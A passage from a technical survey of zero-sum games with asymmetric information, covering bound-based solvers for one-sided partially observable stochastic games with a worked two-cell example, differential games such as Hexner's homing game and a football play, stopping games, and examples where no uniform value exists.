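R is the searcher's payoff, and w(s) is a lower bound on what the searcher gets in state s. Each state has its own lower bound for the same reason that it had its own upper bound in the one-round program for an uninformed minimiser. The weights μ already include the factor x(a), so the program doesn't multiply two unknowns. The optimal lower bounds form a new vector, which the algorithm adds to the list.

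To compute the upper bound, the algorithm solves the dual program, in which the evader chooses joint probabilities of states and actions. The algorithm reads the value of each later belief from the stored points, then stores the resulting number with b.

### Choosing the next belief and stopping

The user sets an accuracy ε for the value at the initial belief. Later rounds count for less, so the bounds can be further apart there. The allowed gap after t rounds is

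ρ(0) = ε, ρ(t + 1) = (ρ(t) − 2δD)/γ,

where D is a small positive number below (1 − γ)ε/(2δ), so that the allowed gap keeps growing.

1. Starting from the initial belief, update both bounds.
2. For every action and observation of the searcher, compute the belief that follows, and its excess, which is the gap between the bounds there minus the allowed gap. Multiply the excess by the probability of reaching that belief.
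3. If the largest product is positive, move to that belief and repeat from step 1. On the way back, update the bounds again at every belief visited.
4. If the gap at the initial belief is at most ε, stop. Otherwise start a new trial.

In step 2, the searcher's actions come from the upper-bound game and the evader's from the lower-bound game. Horák and colleagues prove that if no belief reached under these strategies has too large a gap, one update reduces the gap at the current belief to γρ(t + 1), which equals ρ(t) − 2δD.

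The spare 2δD ensures that the algorithm finishes. In a game, unlike in a problem with one decision-maker, the next belief depends on the opponent's strategy, which may change between trials. After a trial ends at some belief, every belief within distance D of it also has an acceptable gap, so later trials of the same length must end more than D away. Only finitely many beliefs can be that far apart from one another. Trial length is also limited, because ρ(t) eventually exceeds U − L.

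### One trial by hand

In the two-cell game with an initial belief of 3/4 on cell 1 and ε = 0.02, total payoffs are bounded by 1/(1 − 1/2) = 2, so δ = 1 and D must be below 0.005. With D = 0.001, the allowed gaps are 0.02, 0.036 and 0.068.

A searcher who tosses a coin every round wins with probability 2/3 wherever the evader is, so the lower bound starts with the vector (2/3, 2/3). A searcher who could see the evader would win at once, so the upper bound starts at 1 everywhere.

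To compute the lower bound at 3/4, suppose the searcher opens cell 1 with probability x. The lower bounds are then x + (1 − x) × 1/2 × 2/3 in cell 1 and (1 − x) + x × 1/2 × 2/3 in cell 2. Their average, weighted by 3/4 and 1/4, is 1/2 + x/3. This is largest at x = 1, where it equals 5/6 and the new vector is (1, 1/3). The searcher achieves this vector by opening cell 1 first and choosing a cell by a fair coin toss at every later step.

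**The upper bound at 3/4.** Opening cell 1 wins with probability 3/4. The searcher fails with probability 1/4, and what follows is then worth at most 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The new upper bound is 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875.

The gap at 3/4 is now 0.042, still above 0.02. The game continues only if cell 1 is empty, which has probability 1/4. All the evader's moves are equally good in the lower-bound game, because the stored vector had the same value in both cells. If the program returns a coin toss, the next belief is 1/2, where the bounds are 0.667 and 0.917. Their gap of 0.25 exceeds the allowed 0.036, so the trial continues.

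At 1/2 the lower bound is already exact. In the upper-bound game the evader can choose the searcher's next belief and picks 3/4, where the stored bound is lowest. The new upper bound at 1/2 is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.875 = 0.719. If the evader tosses a coin again, the next belief is also 1/2, where the gap between the bounds is 0.052. This is below the allowed 0.068, so the trial stops going deeper and returns to update the bound at 3/4 again. The upper bound there becomes 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 × 0.719 = 0.840.

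| | Lower bound at 3/4 | Upper bound at 3/4 | Lower bound at 1/2 | Upper bound at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| After updating 3/4 | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
| After updating 1/2 | 0.833 | 0.859 | 0.667 | 0.719 |
| After updating 3/4 again | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.667 | 0.719 |

The final gap at 3/4 is 0.007, so the algorithm stops after one trial. The true value is 5/6, or 0.833.

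### Playing from the bounds

The evader can play directly from the upper bound. In each round, it solves the upper-bound game at the searcher's current belief, plays the resulting strategy, and updates the belief. This guarantees that the searcher gets no more than the upper bound at the initial belief.

The searcher cannot rely on the belief, so Horák and colleagues give the searcher a promise to keep instead. The promise is a vector α from the lower bound, which lists a guaranteed amount for each state. In each round the searcher looks for a mixture of actions and a set of next vectors that together keep the promise in every state. After acting and observing, the searcher adopts the vector for that action and observation as the new promise. In the two-cell game the searcher starts with (1, 1/3) and opens cell 1. If it is empty, the searcher can keep the 1/3 only by promising at least 2/3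 in both cells, since the evader may now be in either. The searcher therefore has to toss a coin to choose the next cell, and an evader gains nothing by always staying in cell 2.

Every update preserves both guarantees, so they hold even if the user stops the algorithm early. The difference between the bounds at the initial belief then limits how far the two strategies together can fall short of optimal play.

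### Pursuit, search and patrol experiments

Horák and colleagues tested the algorithm on three kinds of game, with payoffs scaled to a range of 100 points. They ran it on a single processor core and stopped when the gap reached 1 or after ten hours.

In the pursuit games, two pursuers start in one corner of a grid three cells high and try to catch an evader who starts in the opposite corner. In the search games, an attacker tries to cross a graph without meeting the defenders who patrol two checkpoint zones. The attacker can also wait a move to clean up traces. The width of a search game is the number of nodes in each zone.

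| Game | States | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 4.5 seconds |
| Pursuit, 3 × 8 grid | 3,171 | 92,531 | gap of 1.245 after 10 hours |
| Search, width 5, one defender in each zone | 964 | 9,633 | 640 seconds |
| Search, width 5, two defenders in the first zone | 4,656 | 121,239 | 560 seconds |

The 3 × 7 pursuit game took 10,267 seconds, almost three hours. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The larger search game has almost five times as many states as the smaller one but took less time. Horák and colleagues attribute this to the harder coordination problem of a lone defender in the first zone.

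In the patrolling games, an attacker watches a patroller walk around a random graph and decides when and where to strike. The patroller then has a fixed number of moves to reach the target, without knowing that an attack has begun. With three moves, games on the largest graphs, which have 17 vertices, took about 305 seconds to solve. With four moves, the algorithm solved only 70% of the games on these graphs within ten hours, even though the patrolling games have at most 856 states. The average gap on the unsolved games was 3.77.

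Solving the linear programs and discarding redundant vectors and points usually took about 85% of the running time, and the upper-bound programs took the longest. Computing the initial bounds to a tolerance of 0.025 instead of 1 made the pursuit games about ten times faster to solve. Horák and colleagues also reduce the computation by leaving whatever the uninformed player knows out of the belief. For example, the pursuers know their own positions, so their belief covers only the evader's position.

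### Larger and richer models

That saving does not help when the hidden part is very large. If an attacker may control any combination of the 20 computers in a network, there are over a million possible states, and a belief needs a probability for each. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) replaces the belief with a shorter summary, such as the 20 separate probabilities that each computer is compromised. The summary omits any connection between the computers, for example that an attacker who controls one probably controls its neighbour. According to Horák and colleagues, this approach handles larger games than those in their own experiments, but gives up the theoretical guarantees.

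Games without discounting pose a different problem, because the proof that every trial ends depends on the allowed gap growing. Ignoring the small term with D, the gap grows by a factor of 1/γ each round. With ε = 1 and a payoff range of 100, a trial can last 7 rounds if γ is 0.5, 90 if it is 0.95 and 459 if it is 0.99. At γ = 1 the gap never grows, so the proof no longer works. Horák and colleagues expect their approach to extend to undiscounted games to some extent, along the lines of an algorithm for a single decision-maker trying to reach a goal.

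*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) extends the algorithm to a continuous world that the uninformed player perceives through a neural network. Sums over states become integrals, and a vector with one entry per state is no longer enough. The network divides space into regions, and the algorithm must compute how moves carry these regions into one another and where they overlap.

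*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) applies one-sided games to a planner who does not know which of several models of the world is correct. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem with one decision-maker who cannot see the state. The fully informed opponent represents the unknown choice of model, so the uninformed player's security strategy is the plan with the best worst case over all the models. This is useful even without a real adversary, though the plan may be too cautious if the worst model is unlikely.

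### Occupancy states

Suppose the searcher in the two-cell game also has a camera that identifies the wrong cell one time in ten, and the evader cannot see its picture. The information is then not nested, as with the camera that misreads a die, and the searcher's belief cannot serve as a public position.

A solver can use an occupancy state instead, which is the joint probability of the state and everything that each player privately knows, given the strategies used so far. If the evader chose a cell by coin toss, the first occupancy state is:

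| | Camera shows cell 1 | Camera shows cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Evader in cell 1** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Evader in cell 2** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each round adds a new cell and a new picture, which quadruples the table, so it has 1,048,576 entries after ten rounds. With nested information, the searcher's column and the evader's past cells are unnecessary, so the table reduces to the ordinary belief.

The occupancy state depends on both players' strategies, so neither player can compute it during play, and it is used for computing in advance. Kartik and Nayyar's general construction works the same way, with a joint belief about the state and both players' private information. Their recursion gives the value if the game has one, and otherwise gives bounds on the upper and lower values. In the published version, the players may also forget private information, as a device with little memory would,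 so long as they keep the common information. But the recursion does not in general give either player a strategy for the original game. Also, as in one-round games with private information on both sides, the value is no longer convex throughout, so a solver cannot bound it with a single list of vectors and a single list of points.

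## Games in continuous time and space

In a differential game, both players continuously steer a moving system, such as two aircraft, whose motion follows a differential equation. In this section, unlike in the search games above, both players see every position, and only the costs are hidden. The position x, which includes speeds, changes at the rate f(x, u, v), where u and v are the controls of players 1 and 2. In state i, player 1 pays a running cost l_i(x, u, v) per unit of time and a final cost g_i(x) when the game ends at time T. Player 1 knows the state, while player 2 knows only the prior. Except in the stopping games at the end of the section, player 1 minimises the expected total cost and player 2 maximises it.

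Pierre Cardaliaguet proved in 2007 that such a game has a value under certain conditions. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, list them:

- Each player's controls form a closed and bounded set with finitely many dimensions.
- The rate f is smooth, and both f and its first derivatives are bounded.
- The running and final costs are bounded, and a small change in position or controls changes them only a little.
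- Isaacs' condition holds.
- Both players know the dynamics, the prior and the costs in every state. They observe all positions and controls, and forget nothing.

Over a very short time, a control adds to the running cost and pushes the position in some direction, which changes the future cost. Isaacs' condition requires that, for every belief p and every vector ξ of prices on movement,

min over u of max over v of [f(x, u, v) · ξ + Σ_i p_i l_i(x, u, v)]

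stays the same when the min and the max change places. In words, it makes no difference which player has to choose first. The condition always holds when each player steers a separate vehicle and pays for its own fuel, because neither control then affects what the other should be. It fails if the running cost is (u − v)² and both controls lie between −1 and 1. A player 1 who chooses first does best with u = 0 and pays 1, while a player 1 who chooses second can copy v and pay nothing. When the condition holds, the only reason to randomise is to hide information.

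### Why a few actions are enough

A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so a solver cannot list the actions as in a matrix game. Ghimire and colleagues prove that this is seldom necessary, because with I states the informed player needs at most I different actions at any point of the game, and the uninformed player needs at most I + 1.

They first cut time into K steps of length τ. In each step player 1 commits to an action and player 2 replies. Let V_next be the value at the start of the following step. Suppose player 1's action has moved player 2's belief to q. The best cost from there is the non-revealing value

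Ṽ(x, q) = min over u of max over v of [τ Σ_i q_i l_i(x, u, v) + V_next(x + τ f(x, u, v), q)].

By splitting, player 1 can move the belief from p to any beliefs p_s whose average is p. The value is therefore the smallest average cost that a split can achieve:

V(x, p) = min Σ_s λ_s Ṽ(x, p_s), subject to Σ_s λ_s p_s = p.

This is the largest convex function that is nowhere above Ṽ. It is the mirror image of cav u, taken from below the graph because player 1 is now minimizing.

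With I states, the belief has I entries that must add up to 1, so only I − 1 are free and a split never needs more than I beliefs. At each of these beliefs player 1 needs only one action, the u that attains the minimum in Ṽ. Player 1 therefore uses the same set of at most I actions in every state and varies only their probabilities. The uninformed player's strategy comes from the dual game, where the allowance replaces the belief. All I entries of the allowance are free, so the bound rises to I + 1.

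Ghimire and colleagues credit earlier work on repeated games with discovering this structure. In those games, the informed player splits the belief once, at the start. In a differential game, Ṽ changes with the position and the time left, so player 1 may need to split the belief later, or more than once.

The bound makes the game tree much smaller. With 100 actions for each player and ten steps, the full tree has 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ paths. With two states, player 1's tree has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths and player 2's has 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The steps introduce an error, because in the original game player 2 can react during a step. Player 1 therefore loses an amount proportional to τ² per step, and to τ over the whole game. Ghimire and colleagues prove that both players' strategies come as close to optimal as desired when the steps are short enough.

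### Hexner's homing game

In a game that Hexner published in 1979, player 1 knows which of two targets is the real one and tries to finish closer to it than player 2. The payoff also penalizes each player for the force they use.

In a version played on a line, the true target is equally likely to be at −1 or 1. Both players start at rest at 0 and choose their accelerations for one second. Accelerating at rate u adds r_i u² per second to player i's cost, and finishing at distance m from the target adds m². Player 1 wants to minimise their own cost minus player 2's. Here r₁ = 0.025 and r₂ = 0.1, so the same acceleration adds less to player 1's cost.

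Suppose player 1 hides the target until time t. Neither player then has a reason to move, because 0 is the average of the two targets. At time t player 1 heads for the real target, and player 2 sees this and follows. The lowest cost for a player at rest at distance 1 with 1 − t seconds left is

P_i(t) = 1 / (1 + (1 − t)³/(3r_i)).

| Player 1 reveals the target at | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Difference |
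|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.231 | −0.161 |
| 0.25 | 0.151 | 0.416 | −0.265 |
| 0.47 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
| 0.75 | 0.828 | 0.950 | −0.123 |
| never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Waiting increases the penalty both players incur for the trip. The increase is larger for player 2 at first and larger for player 1 after 0.47 seconds, so player 1 should reveal the target at 0.47 seconds. If the players' penalties for manoeuvring are swapped, so that player 2's is lower, the differences change sign and player 1 does best never to reveal the target. Both players then stay at 0 and the difference is 0, whereas player 1 would lose 0.161 by revealing the target at once.

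Ghimire and colleagues solve the general game and find the same pattern, in which player 1 conceals the target completely until a critical time and then reveals it fully. Let p be the probability of one target. Compared with a game in which both players know the target, hiding it changes player 1's cost by 4p(1 − p) times a number that depends only on the time. Before the critical time, this number is negative, which makes the cost a convex function of p. The string then lies on the graph and player 1 reveals nothing. Once the number turns positive, the graph is concave, so the string runs straight from p = 0 to p = 1 and player 1 reveals everything. Partial disclosure, as in Game 3, is never better. Player 2 does not need to randomise and aims at the average target until the disclosure.

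### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Hexner's game belongs to a class in which the position responds linearly to the controls and all costs are quadratic. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) uses this structure to compute player 1's strategy faster. The method separates deciding what to reveal from deciding how to steer, and alternates between two steps.

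1. The outer step holds the signalling plan, which gives the probability of each branch of the tree, at each node and in each state. With two states and ten steps the tree has 1,023 nodes where player 1 chooses, so the plan consists of 2,046 free probabilities.
2. The inner step takes the plan as fixed. Bayes' rule then gives the belief at every node, and averaging the costs with that belief leaves an ordinary game without secrets. The cost from any node onwards is a quadratic function of the position. A Riccati recursion, a standard calculation in control theory, finds its coefficients by working backwards from the last step, and also gives both players' best controls as formulas.

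The solver then computes how the cost at the start would change with each probability in the plan, adjusts the plan to lower that cost, and returns to the inner step. It never searches over steering actions. On a laptop, it solves Hexner's game with ten steps in less than a minute, compared with five minutes for the 2025 method. Its strategies match the exact solution, with a critical time of about 0.5.

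In a second test, a drone must land in one of two zones, at (−1, −1) or (1, 1), while an adversary interferes. The state determines which zone is the target and whether the drone must be accurate mainly horizontally or vertically. The best time for disclosure depends on the position and the belief, so there is no single critical time.

Ghimire and colleagues added random disturbances to the adversary's velocity and compared a drone that followed a strategy computed in advance with one that solved the rest of the game again at every step. Over 1,600 runs, solving again lowered the drone's cost by 0.105 on average (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.123). The difference had a standard deviation of 0.366, so if it was roughly normally distributed, solving again raised the cost in almost four runs out of ten.

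Each new solution took 71.5 milliseconds on average, less than the 100 milliseconds that one step of the game lasts. The standard deviation was 59.6 milliseconds, so some solutions must have taken longer than a step. A real drone would need a fallback for these cases, such as continuing with its previous plan. The method covers only the informed player. The uninformed player's dual game cannot use the quadratic structure as fully, and Ghimire and colleagues leave it to future work.

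### A football play

The largest example in the 2025 work is a play in American football with 11 players on each side. The offence knows which of two plays it is running, while the defence knows only that both are possible. In one, the running back carries the ball straight up the field. In the other, the quarterback throws, and the offence gains from whichever of its players gets furthest forward.

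Each of the 22 players moves in a plane and chooses an acceleration at each of ten time steps. The model makes tackles gradual by blending opponents' velocities and weakening their ability to accelerate as they come close to each other, which keeps the dynamics smooth enough for the existence theorem to apply. Even if each component of a player's acceleration could take only ten values, an ordinary game tree would have 10⁴⁴⁰ paths. With two plays, the offence's tree has 1,024 paths, and the computation finished within 30 minutes on a laptop.

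In the solution the offence moves the same way for both plays during the first half second, then commits to either pushing through the middle or faking and going wide. The defence either closes in on the ball carrier or stays back. Ghimire and colleagues compare the half second with coaching analyses, which put the time before a play becomes clear at roughly one second. The two times have the same order of magnitude, but this is weak evidence that the model describes real football, since its concealment time depends on the assumed speeds, costs and tackles. There is better evidence for the computation itself, because they estimated how much each team could gain by switching to a best response and found that the gain was small by the end.

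### Comparison with general solvers

Hexner's game has a known exact solution, so Ghimire and colleagues use it to compare their method with general solvers for games with hidden information. Most of these solvers require a finite list of actions. In a one-step version of the game, their running time grew as the list went from 16 to 144 actions. The new method doesn't use a list, so its running time stayed the same.

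In a four-step version the methods had similar computing budgets on the same kind of graphics processor:

| Method | Actions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| The new method | continuous | 17 |
| JPSPG, a method for continuous actions | continuous | 24 |
| Deep CFR, based on regret minimisation | 9 | 29 |
| Deep CFR | 16 | 34 |

The new method's actions were also much closer to the exact solution. Its advantage over Deep CFR is partly due to the measure, the average distance from the correct action, because Deep CFR chooses from a list of 9 or 16 actions that may not include one close to the correct action. JPSPG does not have this limitation and still did worse than the new method.

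Reinforcement learning, in which players improve by trial and error, gave a similar result. When players chose from a list of 100 actions, two standard methods, PPO and MMD, did not find the solution, and a third, R-NaD, came closer. The learned strategies were accurate when players instead chose among a few actions that the learning method could adjust, as the theorem allows. Ghimire and colleagues conjecture that the standard methods perform poorly when an optimal strategy gives most actions a probability of zero.

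### Limits of the method

The bound on actions relies on player 1 controlling the belief exactly. If chance also affects the movement or what the players observe, player 1 can no longer place the belief exactly at the chosen points. The formulas then give only a lower bound on the value, which may be below the cost that the informed player, who minimises, can achieve with any strategy. Ghimire and colleagues leave a matching upper bound to future work. In their drone test, which included random disturbances, solving again helped on average, but the test does not show that the resulting strategy is optimal.

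The other difficulty is that shorter time steps make the solution more accurate, but the trees grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two states, 20 steps give player 1 about a million paths and player 2 about 3.5 billion. Player 1's tree is often smaller in practice, because it stops branching once player 1 has revealed the state.

The short computing times above are for one starting position and one prior. Finding the value at all positions and beliefs takes much longer, because a neural network has to learn it step by step, backwards in time, and errors at later times carry over to earlier ones. For Hexner's game with ten steps, this took 27.6 hours, or 10.9 hours with a multigrid scheme, which does part of the work with longer time steps. With the resulting strategy, player 1 hid the target for 0.60 seconds on average, compared with 0.5 in the exact solution.

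### Stopping games

In some games the only decision is when to stop. For example, two firms in a contest may each wait for the other to give up. The payoff depends on the state and on who stops first, and a player's decision to continue is a signal to the other player.

Gensbittel and Grün (2018), in *Zero-sum stopping games with asymmetric information*, give a small example that shows why the informed player must randomise. In this example and the next, player 1 is informed and maximises. The state is good or bad with probability 1/2 each and never changes. These are the payoffs to player 1, which shrink at a constant rate as time passes:

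| | Player 1 stops first | Player 2 stops first | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good state** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Bad state** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Player 1 should never stop in the bad state. If player 1 plans to stop at a fixed time in the good state, player 2 can wait until just after that time. If player 1 has not stopped by then, the state must be bad, so player 2 stops and wins 1. Player 1's gain of 1 in the good state and loss of 1 in the bad state cancel, so this plan guarantees only 0, and no other fixed plan guarantees more.

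Player 2, however, cannot hold player 1 to 0. Player 2's best fixed time to stop is when payoffs have shrunk to half their original size. In the good state player 1 gets 1, either by stopping at once or by waiting for player 2 to stop and getting half of 2. In the bad state player 1 loses 1/2, so the average is 1/4. Without randomisation, player 1 can guarantee 0 and player 2 can only hold player 1 to 1/4, so the game has no value.

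Player 1 can close the gap by randomizing. In the good state, player 1 stops immediately with probability 1/2 and otherwise never stops. If player 1 does not stop, player 2's belief in the good state falls from 1/2 to 1/3. At that belief, the expected payoff if player 2 stops is 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, so player 2 gains nothing by stopping. Player 1 therefore gets 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 on average otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1/4 whatever player 2 does.

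Gensbittel and Grün prove that a broader class of games has a value in randomised stopping times. In these games, the state may change over time as a Markov chain, and player 2 may also have private information, as long as it is independent of player 1's.

With a changing state, the informed player may have to keep randomising. Suppose the state switches between high and low at rate 1 in each direction, and payoffs shrink at rate 0.5. Player 1 receives 7 by stopping first in the high state and 1 in the low state. If player 2 stops first, player 1 receives 10 or 2. The formulas of Gensbittel and Grün give a critical belief of 1/4 in the high state. At a prior of 1/2, player 1 follows this strategy:

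1. If the state is high at the start, stop at once with probability 2/3. If player 1 does not stop, player 2's belief falls to 1/4.
2. From then on, stop at random at a rate of 8/3 per unit of time whenever the state is high.

Without the second step, player 2's belief that the state is high would drift back towards 1/2, since the state keeps changing. Each moment without a stop lowers that belief, and the random stops are just frequent enough to hold it at 1/4. The strategy is worth 5. If player 1 always stopped as soon as the state was high, they would get only 4.5, because player 2 would recognise the low state immediately and stop.

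### Knowing something about the future

*Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, 2026) studies a game in which the informed player knows something about the future, rather than a hidden fact about the present as in the examples so far. Both players watch a Brownian motion that starts between 0 and 1. The game ends when the motion reaches 0 or 1, or when a player stops. Only the informed player knows which of the two it will reach.

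The informed player minimises again. If the informed player stops first, they pay f(x), where x is the current level of the path. If the uninformed player stops first, the payment is g(x), which is smaller, so each player wants the other to stop first. Both payments rise with x, so the uninformed player wants the path to rise.

An informed player who knows that the path will end at 0 just waits. One who knows that it will end at 1 has to pay more the longer they wait, and would do best to stop at once if the opponent were sure never to stop. But if the informed player sometimes stops, the opponent takes the absence of a stop as a sign that the path is more likely to end at 0. The opponent may then stop early and accept the smaller payment.

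De Angelis and colleagues derive the optimal strategies in closed form. The informed player who expects an end at 1 may stop at the start with some probability, and afterwards stops only when the path reaches a new record high. The uninformed player stops when the path has fallen far enough below its record. The problem is solvable because the belief at any moment depends only on the path's current level and its record so far.

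Suppose f(x) = x, g(x) = 3x/4, and the path starts at 1/2. If neither player knows the future, the uninformed player never stops. The value is then 1/2, because the average final level of the path equals its starting level. With foresight, their formulas give the following:

- An informed player who knows that the path will end at 1 stops at the start with probability 3/8. If no stop comes, the uninformed player's probability of an end at 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.385.
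- If the record then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, this informed player stops somewhere along the way with probability 0.36.
- The uninformed player stops when the path has dropped to two thirds of its record.

The informed player pays 0.5 on average if the path will end at 1 and 0.3125 if it will end at 0, so the value is about 0.406. Foresight lowers the informed player's average payment by 0.094, almost a fifth.

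De Angelis and colleagues extend the method from Brownian motion to other continuous random processes in one dimension, and suggest insider trading as an application. The solution depends on the advantage of stopping second and on several technical conditions on f and g. It covers only an insider who knows which end the path will reach. An insider who knew when the path would get there, or its level at some later date, would pose a different problem.

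## When no value exists

A game has a value when the most player 1 can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1. A solver can determine whether the two amounts must be equal by answering four questions.

1. Does the game have finitely many states, actions and signals, and either a known last round or a known discount rate? Then it has a value, whoever knows what. With a known last round, each player has finitely many plans, so the whole game is one large payoff matrix and the minimax theorem applies. A discounted game differs from its first N rounds by an amount that shrinks to zero as N grows, so it has a value too. The other questions matter only if the game is endless or its length is unknown.
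2. Does player 2 know anything that player 1 cannot work out? If so, there may be no uniform value, meaning no single amount that both players can guarantee in every sufficiently long game.
3. Does a hidden state keep changing under the influence of both players? Then the values of longer and longer games may not even settle down to a limit.
4. Is the payoff something other than the long-run average? Then player 2 may be unable to hold player 1 down to what player 1 can guarantee.

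The uniform value does exist, and equals cav u, when the state is fixed, player 1 knows it, player 2 starts with only the prior, both players see all actions, and the payoff is the long-run average.

### Secrets on both sides

Suppose each player knows a private fact, and nature draws the two facts independently. Let p be the probability distribution of player 1's fact and q that of player 2's. The non-revealing value u(p, q) is now the value of one round in which neither player uses their private fact.

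The maxmin is the most that player 1 can guarantee, up to any small error, with a strategy that works in every sufficiently long game. The minmax is the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 in the same sense. As Renault reports, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns proved that

maxmin = cav₁ vex₂ u(p, q), and minmax = vex₂ cav₁ u(p, q).

Here cav₁ means concavifying in p with q fixed, and vex₂ means convexifying in q with p fixed, which gives the largest convex function nowhere above the original. In the maxmin, player 1 commits to a way of revealing information, and player 2 then reveals in whatever way hurts player 1 most. In the minmax, player 2 commits and player 1 responds. The maxmin never exceeds the minmax, and the game has a uniform value exactly when they are equal.

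Mertens and Zamir gave an example in which the maxmin and minmax differ. Player 1 knows whether the first fact is a or a′, player 2 knows whether the second is b or b′, and each possibility has probability 1/2. Each cell lists the payoffs against player 2's four columns, and a single 0 means that all four are 0.

| | a and b | a and b′ | a′ and b | a′ and b′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0 |
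| **Bottom** | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

In every case, one row gives player 1 a payoff of 0 against every column, but player 1 has to know both facts to tell which row it is.

Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of b. In the averaged matrix, Top pays plus or minus (p − q) and Bottom pays plus or minus (1 − p − q). The four columns offer player 2 every combination of signs. Player 2 can therefore make both rows pay a loss, and player 1 picks the smaller one:

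u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

To find the maxmin, we convexify in q first. If player 1 has revealed nothing, p is 1/2, and player 2 does best to reveal everything, so player 1 loses 1/2. If player 1 has revealed everything, p is 0 or 1, and player 2 does best to reveal nothing, so player 1 again loses 1/2. At p = 1/4 or 3/4, player 1 loses 1/4 whatever player 2 reveals. Player 1's payoff as a function of p is shaped like the letter M, as in Game 3, and the string over its peaks has height −1/4. Player 1 secures −1/4 with a lottery that moves player 2's belief to 1/4 or 3/4.

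The minmax comes from concavifying u in p and then convexifying in q. At p = 1/2 and any q, player 1 can split the belief between the points q and 1 − q, where u is 0. The result is 0 for every q, and convexifying it leaves 0. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 by never using its secret, and cannot do better with a strategy that player 1 knows.

The gap arises because each player waits for the other to reveal information first, as Aumann described. If player 2 reveals first, player 1 learns which row is safe and loses nothing from then on. If player 1 reveals first, player 2 can choose how much to reveal in reply.

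### Why long finite games still have a limit

A known last round ends the waiting, and every T-round version of the game has a value v_T. Mertens and Zamir proved that these values converge as T grows, and that the discounted values converge to the same limit as the players become more patient. The limit f is the only function that satisfies both of these equations:

f = vex₂ max{u, f},

f = cav₁ min{u, f}.

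At beliefs where f is below u, player 1 would earn more than the game is worth if neither player revealed anything, so player 2 has to reveal something. Where f is above u, player 1 has to reveal something. Where they are equal, neither player needs to.

Solving the equations for the example gives a limit of −1/8 at equal priors, halfway between the maxmin and the minmax. The solution is easy to check there:

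- With p = 1/2, f is −q(1 − 2q) for q up to 1/4, then −1/8 until q = 3/4, and the mirror image after that. The function u is −|q − 1/2|, which rises above −1/8 only between 3/8 and 5/8. Taking the larger of the two adds a bump in the middle, and convexifying removes it, which leaves −1/8.
- With q = 1/2, f is p − 1/2 for p up to 3/8, then −1/8 until p = 5/8, and the mirror image after that. It is never above u and is already concave, so the second equation changes nothing.

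A player 1 who knows that the game lasts 10,000 rounds can expect to lose about 1/8 a round. A player 1 who knows only that it will be long can guarantee a loss of no more than 1/4 a round. Castellon Koltun and colleagues write that Mertens and Zamir showed that the limit may not exist in such games, but it is the uniform value that may not exist.

The theorems also cover correlated secrets, where player 1's actions can reveal information about player 2's secret too. An action by player 1 can change the joint belief only by multiplying the probability of each combination of secrets by a factor that depends on player 1's own information. The solver therefore concavifies only across beliefs that player 1 can reach this way, and convexifies only across those that player 2 can reach in the corresponding way.

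### Knowing the payoffs but not the opponent's beliefs

*A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) studies a game in which player 1 knows the true payoff matrix and player 2 has only a private clue about it. Player 1 does not know what the clue is, so each player lacks some information.

The following payoffs show what goes wrong.

| | State a: Left | State a: Right | State b: Left | State b: Right |
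|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | −3 | −3 | 5 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nature tosses a fair coin that only player 2 sees. After heads the state is a, and after tails it is a or b with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 sees the state but not the coin, so when the state is a, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 knows the state.

When the belief in state a is p, Top yields 8p − 3 against Left and 5 − 8p against Right. Both are positive only when p is between 3/8 and 5/8, so u rises from 0 at 3/8 to 1 at 1/2 and falls back to 0 at 5/8. Everywhere else player 1 plays Bottom and u is 0. The smallest concave function on or above u equals 1/2 at p = 3/4.

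If player 2 did not see the coin, the game would be one-sided with a prior of 3/4 on state a, and its value would be 1/2. Player 1 would get this by always playing Top in state b. In state a, player 1 would play Top forever with probability 1/3 and Bottom forever with probability 2/3. After seeing Top, player 2 would consider the two states equally likely.

Player 2 can exploit this plan if they have seen the coin. After tails and Top, the probability of state a is 1/4, so player 2 plays Left and gains 1 on average. After heads, player 2 knows that the state is a, plays Right and gains 3. Player 1 loses 5/6 a round instead of earning 1/2.

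No other plan works either. For someone who has not seen the coin, the probability of state a must be below 5/8. Otherwise, player 2 can play Right whatever the coin showed, and Top loses. Player 1 can keep that probability below 5/8 only if player 2's probability of state a after seeing tails is below 5/14, or about 0.36. That is under 3/8, so player 2 can safely play Left after tails and Right after heads. The maxmin is therefore 0.

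Player 2 still has no single strategy that holds player 1 to 0, because using the coin reveals it to a player 1 who knows the strategy, and ignoring it gives up the advantage. Sorin and Zamir show that the minmax always equals the value of the game in which player 1 sees the clue too. Here that value is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

Sorin and Zamir conclude that complete information must cover the "state of the world", which includes each player's beliefs as well as the payoffs. This is the same requirement as nesting, and a solver should treat a game that fails it as one with private information on both sides.

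### Mertens's conjectures and a counterexample

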